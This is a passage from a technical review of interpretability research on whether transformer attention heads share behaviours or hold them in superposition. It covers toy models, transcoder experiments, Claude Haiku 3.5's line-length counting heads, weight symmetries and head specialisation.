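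$$\frac{\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell(1+\omega s_\ell) - \frac{\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell(1-\omega s_\ell) = \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell s_\ell$$

The average response, which doesn't depend on the query, cancels out, leaving the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give. The trained heads had ω of about 0.13 and μ of about 3.5, so 2μω was about 0.9.

With two responses and four heads, the model learned one pair of heads for each response, and each pair used only the four relevant numbers. With three heads, every head contributed to both responses, and one acted as a negative head for the first response and a positive head for the second. He, Pan and colleagues found that the three heads together approximate the same predictor as the four, which they call superposition.

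A simplified version with whole numbers shows how it works. The first three columns after the head's name give its attention strength for each group of numbers, and the last two give its output:

| Head | Numbers 1–2 | Numbers 3–4 | Numbers 5–6 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

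We find how much a group of numbers affects a response by multiplying each head's attention strength for that group by its output for that response, then adding the products. For response 1, numbers 1–2 get 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, numbers 3–4 get 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and numbers 5–6 get 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. So the two relevant groups count equally and the irrelevant one has no effect. For response 2, the totals are 0, 3 and 3. The outputs for each response also add up to zero, which removes the average. The mixed head alone would make numbers 5–6 affect response 1, but the negative head cancels that effect.

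This doesn't meet the strict definition of attention superposition, because there are three heads for only two tasks. Three heads could also divide the work more simply. One head could attend according to the numbers relevant to response 1 and add only to that response, another could do the same for response 2, and a third could attend to all examples equally and subtract the average from both. When the attention strengths are small, this gives the same predictor. In general, N tasks need only N + 1 heads, because the tasks can share the head that subtracts the average. A model with fewer than two heads per task therefore doesn't necessarily have too few.

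When He, Pan and colleagues gave the model too few heads, two for the two responses, it used one predictor for both responses rather than fitting in a separate one for each. That predictor put slightly more weight on the two numbers that the responses share (about 0.13, compared with 0.12). The result fits the sparsity condition for superposition, because every input requires both responses, so any interference between the tasks would occur every time.

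He, Pan and colleagues examined the mixed arrangement only for two tasks and three heads, where the learned pattern varied between runs. They expect it whenever there are more than two heads but fewer than two per task. That includes cases with many more tasks than heads, such as ten tasks and three heads. Such a case would be a much stronger test if the tasks also took turns instead of always occurring together.

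### Spreading without a shortage

Other small trained models spread behaviours across heads even when they have enough heads. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) compares models with two, three and four heads that add five-digit numbers. All three can learn the task. In the two-head model, a single head attends to several pairs of digits, apparently because it does several jobs. In the three-head model, the heads have separate attention patterns, and ablating any of them increases the loss. In the four-head model, two heads have the same pattern, and ablating either increases the loss, so they seem to split one job. The same task can therefore produce polysemantic heads or a distributed behaviour, depending on how many heads the model has.

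*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a similar surplus in a two-layer model with four heads per layer. It reports that one head in the first layer handled most of the previous-token behaviour, while several heads in the second layer shared the induction behaviour. It attributes the difficulty of identifying each head's role to this redundancy.

A result on another small transformer is harder to interpret. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) looks at heads in the model's second layer that don't attend perfectly to the tokens they seem to need. The researchers sharpened each head's attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which moves weight towards the highest-scoring tokens. Sharpening a head improved its performance when all the other heads were ablated, but often worsened the whole model's performance when they were active.

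The imperfect attention therefore seems useful in combination with the other heads. The researchers suggest superposition as the reason, but call the evidence preliminary. Heads can also depend on one another without holding extra behaviours. For example, if two heads contribute to the same signal and have adjusted to each other's strength, sharpening one could make the total too large. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to identify what else the imperfect attention contributes.

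### From toy models to language models

The model with five attention features shows that gradient descent can find overlapping arrangements when sparse behaviours outnumber the heads and a nonlinear step follows. Language models plausibly have sparse behaviours, since most behaviours aren't needed for most texts. They also have MLP layers after their attention layers, and these could filter out some of the interference. But the toy model doesn't show how real heads could form the mixed patterns.

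Unlike a toy layer, a language model can also place a behaviour in another layer, compute part of it in an MLP, or use the many dimensions of one head to keep several roles apart. Any of these could ease the shortage of heads that toy models are designed to have. We therefore can't infer how strong the pressure towards superposition is from the number of heads in a language model.

Factual recall looks like a promising place to find a real example, because a model probably knows more kinds of facts than it has heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began partly as a search for attention head superposition in factual recall, and it suggests that heads might combine to extract the right fact, but it leaves finding an example to future work. It also reports that several heads often seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text, though these heads might only be redundant.

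The skip-trigram experiment suggests that counting kinds of facts won't answer the question either. A head that copies whatever attributes earlier layers have stored at a name could help recall birthplaces, professions and languages with one operation. Researchers would have to show that the facts need separate attention behaviours before comparing the number of kinds with the number of heads, just as the case for superposition in the first toy model depended on skip-trigrams needing separate heads.

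## Are single behaviours in real language models spread across several heads?

Researchers studying a language model, unlike a toy model, first have to find the behaviours. Some train a replacement for a whole attention layer and check whether its pieces need several heads each. Others choose one behaviour that the model performs well and trace the heads that produce it. Tracing has found clear cases of several heads sharing a behaviour, but neither method has produced an example that researchers agree is attention superposition.

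### Replacing a layer with smaller pieces

Jermyn and colleagues trained a multi-token transcoder to replace one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. It imitates the layer using 100,000 features, each of which moves one kind of information.

An encoder at the source position takes the residual-stream vector there and computes how active each feature is, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The transcoder then moves these activations to later positions. It doesn't compute attention of its own. Instead, it takes the attention patterns that the layer's heads produced on the same text and mixes them, using weights it has learned for each feature. At the destination, a decoder multiplies the activation that arrives by a fixed output vector. Leaving out constant terms, the transcoder's prediction for position t is

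$$y_t = \sum_i \Big( \sum_s P^i_{ts}\, f_i(x_s) \Big)\, d_i, \qquad P^i = m_{i0}\, I + \sum_h m_{ih} A^h$$

Here f_i(x_s) is the activation of feature i at source position s, d_i is the feature's output vector, A^h is the attention pattern of head h, and m_ih is the feature's loading on that head. The identity matrix I works like an extra head that always attends to the current token, so a feature can also represent computation that moves no information between positions.

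Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at "Maria" and loadings of 1 on head 1 and 0.5 on head 2. If a later position attends to "Maria" with a weight of 0.6 in head 1 and 0.2 in head 2, the mixed weight is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the transcoder adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the feature's output vector at that later position.

Training minimises the squared error of the prediction, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Many of the resulting features had attention patterns that made sense. One attended to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features loaded mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several of these features often had almost identical loadings, as if a fixed group of heads implemented them all.

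Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do this, because softmax gives only positive weights. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for, though they suggest a comparison with edge detectors in vision, which respond to differences between neighbouring points.

### One head per feature

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of the transcoder in which each feature could use the pattern of only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features as the original. Its features also looked worse and attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and asked readers to treat the whole report like preliminary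 results shared at a lab meeting.

The comparison rules out the simple explanation that several heads have identical attention patterns and each copies a different part of the same token. The transcoder takes only the attention patterns from the heads and learns its own output vectors, so a feature limited to one head could use that head's pattern and still write everything those heads write together. Heads that attend identically therefore give the freer version no advantage.

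A transcoder can use fewer features by spreading one across heads that attend to the same thing in slightly different ways. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a two-layer model that is active in questions beginning with "Which". The three heads that contributed most to it all moved information from "Which" tokens. On one text with two such tokens, one head attended mostly to the more recent token and another attended about equally to both. If both heads write in the same direction, a transcoder can combine their attention patterns in one feature, but it needs two features if each must use a single head. The combined feature would be a distributed behaviour, but the model would not necessarily have more behaviours than heads.

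The freer version might also do better because it is more flexible. Suppose one head moves information from "Maria" to verbs and adds (2, 1) there, while another moves it to pronouns and adds (1, 2). These are separate behaviours with one head each. A feature limited to one head can reproduce one of them exactly but must leave out the other, so its squared error is 5. A feature that can use both heads can write (1.5, 1.5) in both places, for a total squared error of 1. The freer version would then look better in the comparison because it merged two behaviours that the model keeps separate.

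Merging doesn't easily explain why the features limited to one head were harder to interpret, since features that combine unrelated behaviours should be the confusing ones. But the researchers judged interpretability by inspecting features, and they give no score for it. As a control, they could build a layer in which every behaviour has its own head, train both versions of the transcoder on it, and measure the gap between them.

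Results from two other ways of breaking up attention layers also suggest that heads share behaviours. He and colleagues found that about 25% of the units they learned were spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that none of their query or key pieces belonged to just one head, though they call this only indirect evidence of distributed computation.

### Does the choice of what to move depend on where it goes?

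Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the conditions for where information moves (the QK side) are coupled to what information moves (the OV side). They did this because a single attention behaviour would be hard to define if a layer moved a fixed set of features through whichever heads attended. If the two sides are coupled, a method that learns both together should find better features than one that learns the features first.

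They first compared transcoder features with features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, moving each autoencoder feature through whichever head moved it most in the given text. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers took as weak evidence of coupling. The comparison isn't quite even, because limiting each autoencoder feature to one head favours the transcoder, while letting that head differ between texts favours the autoencoder.

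In a second test, they trained an encoder only as part of a sparse autoencoder, without attention. They then trained a separate decoder to move the encoder's features, with one head per feature, without letting this training change the encoder. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary one-head transcoder, and often attended broadly or had several meanings. These features reproduced the layer slightly better than the ordinary transcoder's when very few were active and the error was high, but otherwise about as well or substantially worse.

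Both models in this test had one head per feature, so the ability to combine heads can't explain the difference. However, only the ordinary transcoder could adjust its encoder to the layer it was imitating, which would probably give it some advantage even without coupling. The more interesting result is therefore the difference in how readable the features were, which suggests that "moves the subject's name to the verb" is a more natural unit than "represents the subject's name" with a head attached afterwards.

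### Sharing between layers

A multi-token transcoder covers only one layer, so it can't show whether a behaviour is spread across several layers. To look for this spread, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on value vectors, the compressed vectors that heads compute at each token before any attention. One autoencoder covered all the heads in layer 4, another covered all the heads in layer 10, and a third covered both layers together.

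To reach the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

The same halving could occur just because heads in both layers read the same information. They compute their values from the residual stream at the same token, and much of what is there at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. Suppose a token has 20 features and the values in both layers contain all of them. Two separate dictionaries would have 40 active features, because each feature appears in both, while a joint dictionary would need only 20. This would happen even if the heads in layer 10 used the information for something completely different, because value vectors don't show where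 the information goes.

The researchers picked layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads, so two layers chosen at random might share less. They combined the errors of the separate autoencoders by adding them and dividing by the square root of 2. This formula turns two errors of 0.2 into 0.28, while an average would give 0.2, so some of the gain might come from the formula, depending on how they normalised the errors.

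The result therefore shows that heads in different layers have similar information available to move. To show that the heads share a behaviour, researchers would also have to compare the texts and positions where each head moves that information.

### Counting characters with several heads

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives much firmer evidence that heads share a behaviour, because it works out how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It predicts line breaks correctly by the third line of prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

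The model represents the character count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that these averages lie on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or the largest counts would need very long vectors.

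Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. After a line break, each head attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The heads switch at different points. One attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, and then to roughly the previous four to eight tokens.

The OV circuit turns this attention into a rough estimate of the line's length so far. If a head attends to the newline for the line's first s tokens and later spreads its attention over at most r tokens, attention to the newline means the line is still short. A token has about four characters on average, so the head then promotes character counts near 4s. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, at least s + r tokens have passed, and it promotes counts near 4(s + r). For s = 4 and r = 8, these estimates are 16 and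 48 characters. The head also corrects its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Each head's output stays close to a straight line, because it mostly moves between two vectors, one for the newline and one for ordinary tokens. The curve appears only when we add the heads together. A simplified example with two heads shows how:

| Tokens since the newline | Output of head A | Output of head B | Sum |
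|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 8 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 12 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Head A has the same output after 8 and 12 tokens, and head B has the same output after 4 and 8. The sum of their outputs is different after 4, 8 and 12 tokens, and the path through these three sums has a corner that neither head could produce alone. With more heads changing at different points, the path becomes a smoother curve.

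In the model, the combined output of the five heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding the important heads of the second layer, for a total of 11, raises this to 0.97. Individual heads in the second layer can write curved outputs because the first layer has already put a curve into the vectors they attend to.

### Three heads that measure the space left

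Another group of heads compares the current count with the line width. The model stores the width of each line at its newline token, so a head can compare the two through its attention score, with the count in the query and the width in the key.

We can see how this works if we represent a number n by a point on a circle, at an angle of 2n degrees. Without any rotation, the dot product of the points for a count i and a width k is largest when i and k are equal. If the query weights rotate the count by 16 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(2(k − i − 8)°), which is largest when exactly 8 characters remain. The real heads do something similar on a curve with more dimensions. With one dimension, the score would be the count times the width, which keeps growing instead of peaking at the right distance.

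Gurnee and colleagues found three such boundary heads in one layer, each with a different offset, and similar sets in other layers. A head that responds most strongly at one distance responds equally at pairs of distances on either side of it. One of the three gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so its output alone isn't enough to determine whether a ten-letter word will fit. Its output varies most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, the second head's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is again nearly a straight line, and the three outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values.

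After finding one of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature. This is good evidence that they understand the group, since they could not have predicted missing heads from a list of those that matter for line breaks.

The researchers also tested whether the combined representation affects the model's predictions. In a text where the next word was "aluminum", replacing the part of the activations that encodes the remaining space changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing that part on other text had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. These tests show that the model uses the combined representation, but they don't measure how much it depends on each head.

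Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in records of changes to code. In another experiment, the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. These heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

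The exact geometry may not carry over to other tasks or models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Tasks that required combining several positions or extracting meaning gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The twisting by attention heads was also 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma-2 models.

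This case shows that at least one real language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, spreads a single behaviour over several heads. It is much weaker evidence for attention superposition. The five counting heads together compute one quantity, and so do the three boundary heads, so nothing here shows more behaviours than heads. One boundary head's output can fit two different distances, but these are two values of the same quantity. The curve also packs many values into few dimensions, so distant counts partly overlap. Gurnee and colleagues relate this overlap to interference in feature superposition, but it is in the residual stream and doesn't require the heads to hold extra behaviours.

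### Heads that only look like duplicates

Before concluding that heads share a behaviour, researchers have to check that each head does the same thing. Induction heads seem so plentiful that many look redundant. Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two, 5.1 and 5.5, and Kissane and colleagues noticed a difference between them when they examined the features associated with each. The features of 5.5 were active when a single token matched an earlier one, as in standard induction, while those of 5.1 were active when at least two tokens in a row matched, such as "A B" after an earlier "A B C".

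They checked this without the autoencoder, using random sequences in which they controlled the length of the match. Both heads attended more to the correct token as the match grew longer, but head 5.1 improved abruptly once the match reached two tokens. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct prediction also jumped, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

The most direct evidence came from real text. Where several tokens matched, the researchers changed the earlier tokens so that only one match remained. The average attention from head 5.1 to the token that induction would copy fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while for head 5.5 it was still about 0.45. They also found signs of the same division in GPT-2 Medium.

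The usual test for induction heads would miss this difference. It repeats a long random sequence, so after the first token or two of the repeat, every token comes at the end of a long match. Both heads respond to these tokens, so they look like duplicates.

The two specialised heads can both attend to the same token and promote the same continuation when a long match occurs, so long-match induction is partly distributed. But a researcher who knows both rules can describe each head separately, and can predict that ablating 5.1 should matter little when only one token matches. A similar check would be useful for the two heads in Pythia-160M that contribute almost equally to induction on the word "you". If one responds mainly to long matches, the two could have different roles despite their similar contributions.

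### What would count as a confirmed example?

Jermyn and colleagues differ from Luger and colleagues over what "attention superposition" means and what evidence is enough to show it, although several researchers worked on both reports. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" from comparisons across whole layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were asking for one worked-out case in which the behaviour becomes clear only when a few heads are viewed together.

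By that standard, each line-breaking head is too easy to interpret on its own. The description "attends to the newline when a certain number of characters remain" fits a single boundary head well, even if the model needs three of them.

Luger and colleagues also suggest looking for an attention version of an earlier finding, in which a feature for Hebrew text was hidden in the weak activations of many neurons. Each head would have an obvious role where it acts strongly, and a further behaviour would appear only in the combined weak activity of many heads. They would then like to see a toy model that reproduces a real case, once one has been found, because it isn't clear that existing toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

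The lack of a confirmed example is only weak evidence that none exist, because most methods for inspecting heads would miss one. Researchers usually start with the texts on which a head is most active, or with features that come mostly from one head. A behaviour made up of weak contributions from many heads would rarely appear in either.

A problem with the proposed standard is that how hard a head is to interpret depends on who studies it and with what tools. The head that attends to the odd one out in a list of places seemed to follow no rule until Luger and colleagues wrote special sentences for it, and they explained part of its behaviour without looking for other heads that shared it. The heads in a group might seem unreadable only because nobody has studied them enough. A convincing case would therefore need a description of the group that predicts its combined output on new text, and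 evidence that good descriptions of the individual heads do not predict it.

Even this wouldn't show that the strict definition is met, because that definition requires more behaviours than heads. Three heads could jointly perform one behaviour that can't be understood from any single head, which would meet only Luger and colleagues' definition. To show that the strict definition is met, researchers would have to find at least four behaviours overlapping in those three heads.

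Researchers could look for candidates among the multi-token transcoder's features by picking those that the one-head version fails to reproduce. They could then find the heads these features load on and study each head on a broad sample of text. If every head has a readable rule, as in line breaking, the feature is an ordinary distributed behaviour. If the heads make sense only together, researchers could ablate them one at a time and check whether one behaviour starts to look like another.

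## Does the architecture make the head a natural unit?

Each attention head has its own softmax, so in general we can't freely mix the weights of two heads and keep the layer's output the same on every input. If we could, the boundary between them would have no significance, and heads would just be a convenient way to cut up a large matrix. We can, however, freely mix the dimensions inside a head without changing the output.

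### Changing the basis inside a head

A head's output depends on its value and output weights only through their product, so for any invertible matrix N with d_head rows and columns,

$$(W_V N)(N^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O = W_{OV}$$

We can rotate, stretch or mix the value dimensions without changing the head's output, as long as the output weights undo the change. We can also transform the queries in these ways if the keys undo the change, because the attention pattern depends only on W_QK.

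A single value dimension therefore has no meaning of its own. Suppose the first dimension holds a token's spelling and the second holds its grammatical class. An equivalent head could hold their sum in the first and their difference in the second.

A space has a privileged basis if the architecture treats certain directions differently, which makes features more likely to align with them. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because we could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. The value space inside a head has no privileged basis either.

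### Why heads don't mix

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that heads with different QK circuits cannot replace one another. Let A_h be the QK matrix of head h, including the scaling factor, and B_h its OV matrix. Suppose that for texts X of every length,

$$\sum_h \mathrm{softmax}(X A_h X^{\top})\, X B_h = 0$$

If all the A_h are different, every B_h must be zero. So such heads can cancel out on every input only if each of them writes nothing.

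If two layers always give the same output, their difference is a sum over the heads of both layers that always equals zero. Within each layer the QK matrices all differ, so a head can only cancel against a head in the other layer with the same QK and OV matrices. The two layers must therefore contain the same heads, perhaps in a different order. The proof also assumes that the matrices have the highest rank their size allows, which holds for almost all possible weights.

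*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts the ways to reorder the eight coordinates of two heads with four dimensions each. Only 1,152 of the 40,320 reorderings keep each head's coordinates together. The other 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads and don't in general preserve the output. In a numerical check on a layer with four heads, swapping a single coordinate between heads changed the output.

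Softmax causes this rigidity. Without it, we could replace two heads with two new ones and get the same output. One new head would have the sum of the original QK matrices and half the sum of the OV matrices. The other would have the difference of the QK matrices and half the difference of the OV matrices. The unwanted terms would cancel, although the new heads might have to be wider. With softmax this fails, because the softmax of a sum of scores is not the sum of the softmaxes.

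Splitting a layer into heads also reduces the redundant freedom in its weights. A layer 512 dimensions wide has about a million weights in its four large matrices. With a single full-width head, half of the freedom in these weights would be redundant, because we could freely choose two 512 × 512 changes of basis. With eight heads, we can freely choose only sixteen 64 × 64 changes, about 6% of the total. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives a similar figure, suggesting that about 90% of the parameters have "meaning" under some descriptions of these networks.

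These results apply to a single attention layer considered over all possible inputs. In a trained model, a layer receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce, so two layers could differ in ways that never show up on real text. Whether the function of a deep network with softmax attention determines its weights up to such symmetries is an open problem, according to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026).

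### Two heads with the same attention pattern

The proof requires the heads to have different QK matrices. Two heads with the same QK matrix have the same attention pattern on every text, so value dimensions can be moved freely between them.

Suppose two heads with d_head = 1 both put all their attention on a token whose spelling has the value 3 and whose grammatical class has the value 1. In the original version, head 1 moves the spelling and head 2 moves the class. In a rewritten version, head 1 reads the sum of the two values and writes along (½, ½), while head 2 reads the difference and writes along (½, −½).

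| | Original output | Rewritten output |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Head 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Total | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The totals agree for any values of spelling and class, but not if the heads attend differently. Suppose head 1 still attends fully to the token but head 2 attends to a position with a value of zero. The original heads then add (3, 0), and the rewritten ones add (2, 2).

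Two 64-dimensional heads with the same attention pattern act as one head with 128 value dimensions, and we can divide those dimensions between them however we like. We can also split one head in two. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a head gives the same output as two heads that both have its QK circuit, with its OV matrix multiplied by α in one and by 1 − α in the other.

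Trained heads are unlikely to have exactly equal QK matrices, but if their patterns are similar, the exchange changes the layer's output only slightly. If the weights on the token above are 0.9 and 0.85, the original heads add (2.7, 0.85) and the rewritten ones add (2.65, 0.95). The more similar two heads' patterns are on real text, the less the boundary between them matters. If several heads all attend to the previous token, the layer's function hardly determines which of them copies the spelling. An ablation would still give an answer, but the answer might be different in another layer that behaves almost identically.

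### Rotary position encoding

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which reduces the freedom on the QK side. It rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, only the rotation for the distance between them remains:

$$x_m W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^{\top} x_n^{\top}$$

The rotation R lies between the queries and the keys, so a change of basis in the queries now cancels against one in the keys only if the change commutes with the rotations. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, so mixing two pairs would change how the score depends on distance. The fastest pair completes a full turn in about six tokens, while the slowest takes thousands.

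Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, with rotary encoding, the only freedom left on the QK side is to rotate and scale each pair of dimensions separately. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the free parameters on that side from 4,096 to 64. The OV side keeps all its freedom, and heads still can't mix with each other. A rotary head therefore has a partly privileged basis for matching tokens, but no privileged basis for the information it moves. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding doesn't restrict the QK side in this way, because it only adds a position vector to the layer's input.

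### A privileged division need not match the features

Neurons can be changed in even fewer ways than heads without changing what the network computes. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so in general we can only reorder and rescale neurons. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* compares a head to a neuron whose output is a vector, and whose output space can undergo any invertible change instead of only rescaling.

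Many neurons are polysemantic even though neuron activations have a privileged basis, because letting sparse features overlap can be more advantageous than aligning them with neurons. A privileged basis therefore does not guarantee that each unit has one meaning, or that neurons are easier to interpret than heads.

A head has only one attention pattern on a given text, so a behaviour that needs its own pattern benefits from having its own head. But two behaviours that occur at different positions or in different texts can share a head with little interference, since each can determine the attention where it occurs. The symmetry argument therefore supports treating heads as separate parts, but gives no reason to expect each head to have only one job.

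### The boundary is a design choice

A model's designers choose how many heads each layer has and how wide they are. GPT-3, for example, has 96 heads per layer. This choice can change what each head does, as it did in the toy models that learned addition.

In some architectures, heads also share parts. In multi-query attention, each head in a layer has its own queries, but all of them share one set of keys and values, which makes the model faster but lowers its quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, is a compromise in which the heads in each group share one set of keys and values.

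If four heads form such a group, any change of basis in their values has to be undone in the output weights of all four. The heads can attend to different tokens and write different things, but they all read the same d_head dimensions of the residual stream. A researcher can still ablate one head's output, but editing the value weights affects the whole group.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the information for every head's keys and values into one short vector per token. Each head then uses its own weights to expand this vector into different keys and values, but anything the heads move has to pass through the same compressed vector. A small part of the keys, which carries the rotary encoding, bypasses it. In all these designs, each head still has its own queries, softmax and output weights.

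Giving each head its own softmax is also a design choice. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a simplified task in which a layer must pick out the one informative token in a sequence of noise. With a separate softmax, a head that finds no match still has to spread a total weight of one over the tokens, so it adds noise. The best attention rule for their task divides each head's exponentiated scores by a sum over all the heads, which lets a head with weak scores contribute almost nothing. Under that rule, each head's weights depend on the other heads' scores, so the heads are less independent than in an ordinary transformer.

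### Why many small heads help

The usual reason for having many heads is that a token may need to attend to several places at once. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, shows that many heads can help even when every token needs only one target.

Adler asks how many relations of the form "item i attends to item j" a layer can store when its total key dimension (the number of heads times the width of each head) is fixed. In the main case, each of m items has exactly one target. The items' embeddings overlap because they have only d dimensions, and d is much smaller than m.

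Adler's construction first estimates which item an embedding stands for by comparing it with the embeddings of all the items. The right item gets a score of 1, but the overlap gives the others small scores too. These errors add up over all the targets that a head handles. For a head of width d_k with B targets, the noise grows as

$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

while the signal grows as d_k. To keep the signal ahead, d_k must be at least proportional to (B/d)² log m. If h heads divide the targets equally, B = m/h, and the total key dimension is proportional to

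$$h\left(\frac{m}{hd}\right)^2 \log m = \frac{m^2 \log m}{h\,d^2}$$

Doubling the number of heads therefore halves the total key dimension, until each head has only about d targets. There are then m/d heads, and each still needs a width proportional to log m. With m = 512 items and d = 64 dimensions, eight heads need about an eighth of the total key dimension that a single head would need. Adler cautions that this comparison holds within one type of construction and doesn't rule out a better single-head design.

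Trained models followed the prediction closely. In a simplified layer that takes the highest score from any head, the smallest total key dimension that worked was about 1.19 × m log m / d. The heads at that threshold were between 5 and 24 dimensions wide. Several heads still had an advantage when Adler added softmax.

It also appeared in a full transformer layer with token embeddings from GPT-2. The layer had to memorise a partner for each of 6,144 tokens, then find the pair in the text containing that partner and output the pair's other token. All the relevant information was at one position, so attending to several positions was never necessary. Models with two, four or eight heads beat a single head at every total key dimension from 64 to 512. At 256 and above, some single-head runs failed completely, and the rest levelled off at about 81% accuracy. Too many heads could also hurt performance,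 as with eight heads of only eight dimensions each.

A layer may have 96 heads because narrow heads reduce interference, rather than because it has 96 jobs to do, which weakens the inference from many heads to many roles. Adler's construction divides items among heads arbitrarily, so a head could store relations that have nothing in common. Adler also suggests that several heads may store the same valuable relation to reduce noise. Pressure on capacity could therefore favour both polysemantic heads and distributed behaviours. But the theory counts relations that a layer has to memorise individually, whereas a general rule such as induction covers a huge number of token pairs without storing each one.

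### Which behaviours get their own head?

The boundaries between heads seem to affect how models learn some behaviours, since induction and attention to the previous token occur largely in heads that researchers can identify. If the boundaries had no effect on training, we would expect each behaviour to be spread over many heads in its layer.

One possible predictor is how strong a pattern is in the data relative to the dataset's size. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how often the best head's strongest attention linked a word to the word it grammatically depends on. The score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the model's prediction error changed abruptly along with it.

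To explain such jumps, they analysed the kind of task that Sagitova and colleagues studied, with one informative token among noise. In one version, the signal in that token has a constant part and a part that randomly flips sign. A head scores each token by its dot product with a single learned vector, so a head whose vector matches the positive sign of the flipping part will miss the negative one. Two heads can cover one sign each. With little data, both heads use only the constant part. Above a threshold amount of data, each head takes a different sign, and the layer gets better at finding the token.

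Heads can also differ without having learned anything useful. When the penalty on large weights was weak, the two heads had different weights over a range of dataset sizes only because they had fitted random noise in the training samples. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have different roles.

In another version, the signal had several features of different strengths. The heads learned the strongest feature first, and each weaker one required more data. The same order can appear during training, as a model sees more data with every step. Sagitova and colleagues found that all the heads first move together towards the average signal, then separate and learn the remaining features one by one. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the separation began about ten times later than the shared movement.

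On this account, a frequent pattern with a large effect on the loss, such as repeated text, would get specialised heads early, and weaker patterns would get them later. The symmetry argument also suggests that there is a reason for a behaviour to stay in one head only if it needs an attention pattern that other behaviours don't share. Behaviours that can use the same attention pattern could be in any of the heads that have it.

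Neither condition has been tested as a predictor in a large language model. In the solvable models, each head has only one learned vector and no value weights of its own. Catteau and colleagues also provided two heads for every feature in the version with several strengths, so their results don't cover what happens to weak features when there aren't enough heads, which is when attention superposition would be most likely. They suggest looking for separate thresholds for individual grammatical relations. Researchers could extend this by training models with different numbers of heads and checking whether the relations that appear last are most often spread over several heads.

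## Can an attention layer be rewritten in units other than heads?

Researchers can look for better units than heads by training new parts to reproduce what an attention layer does. If each part is simple and only a few are active at a time, the parts may correspond to elementary pieces of attention computation, called attention units. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders apply the same idea elsewhere in a model. An attention unit is harder to find because it has to specify both where it attends and what information it moves.

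### Thousands of heads with one-dimensional outputs

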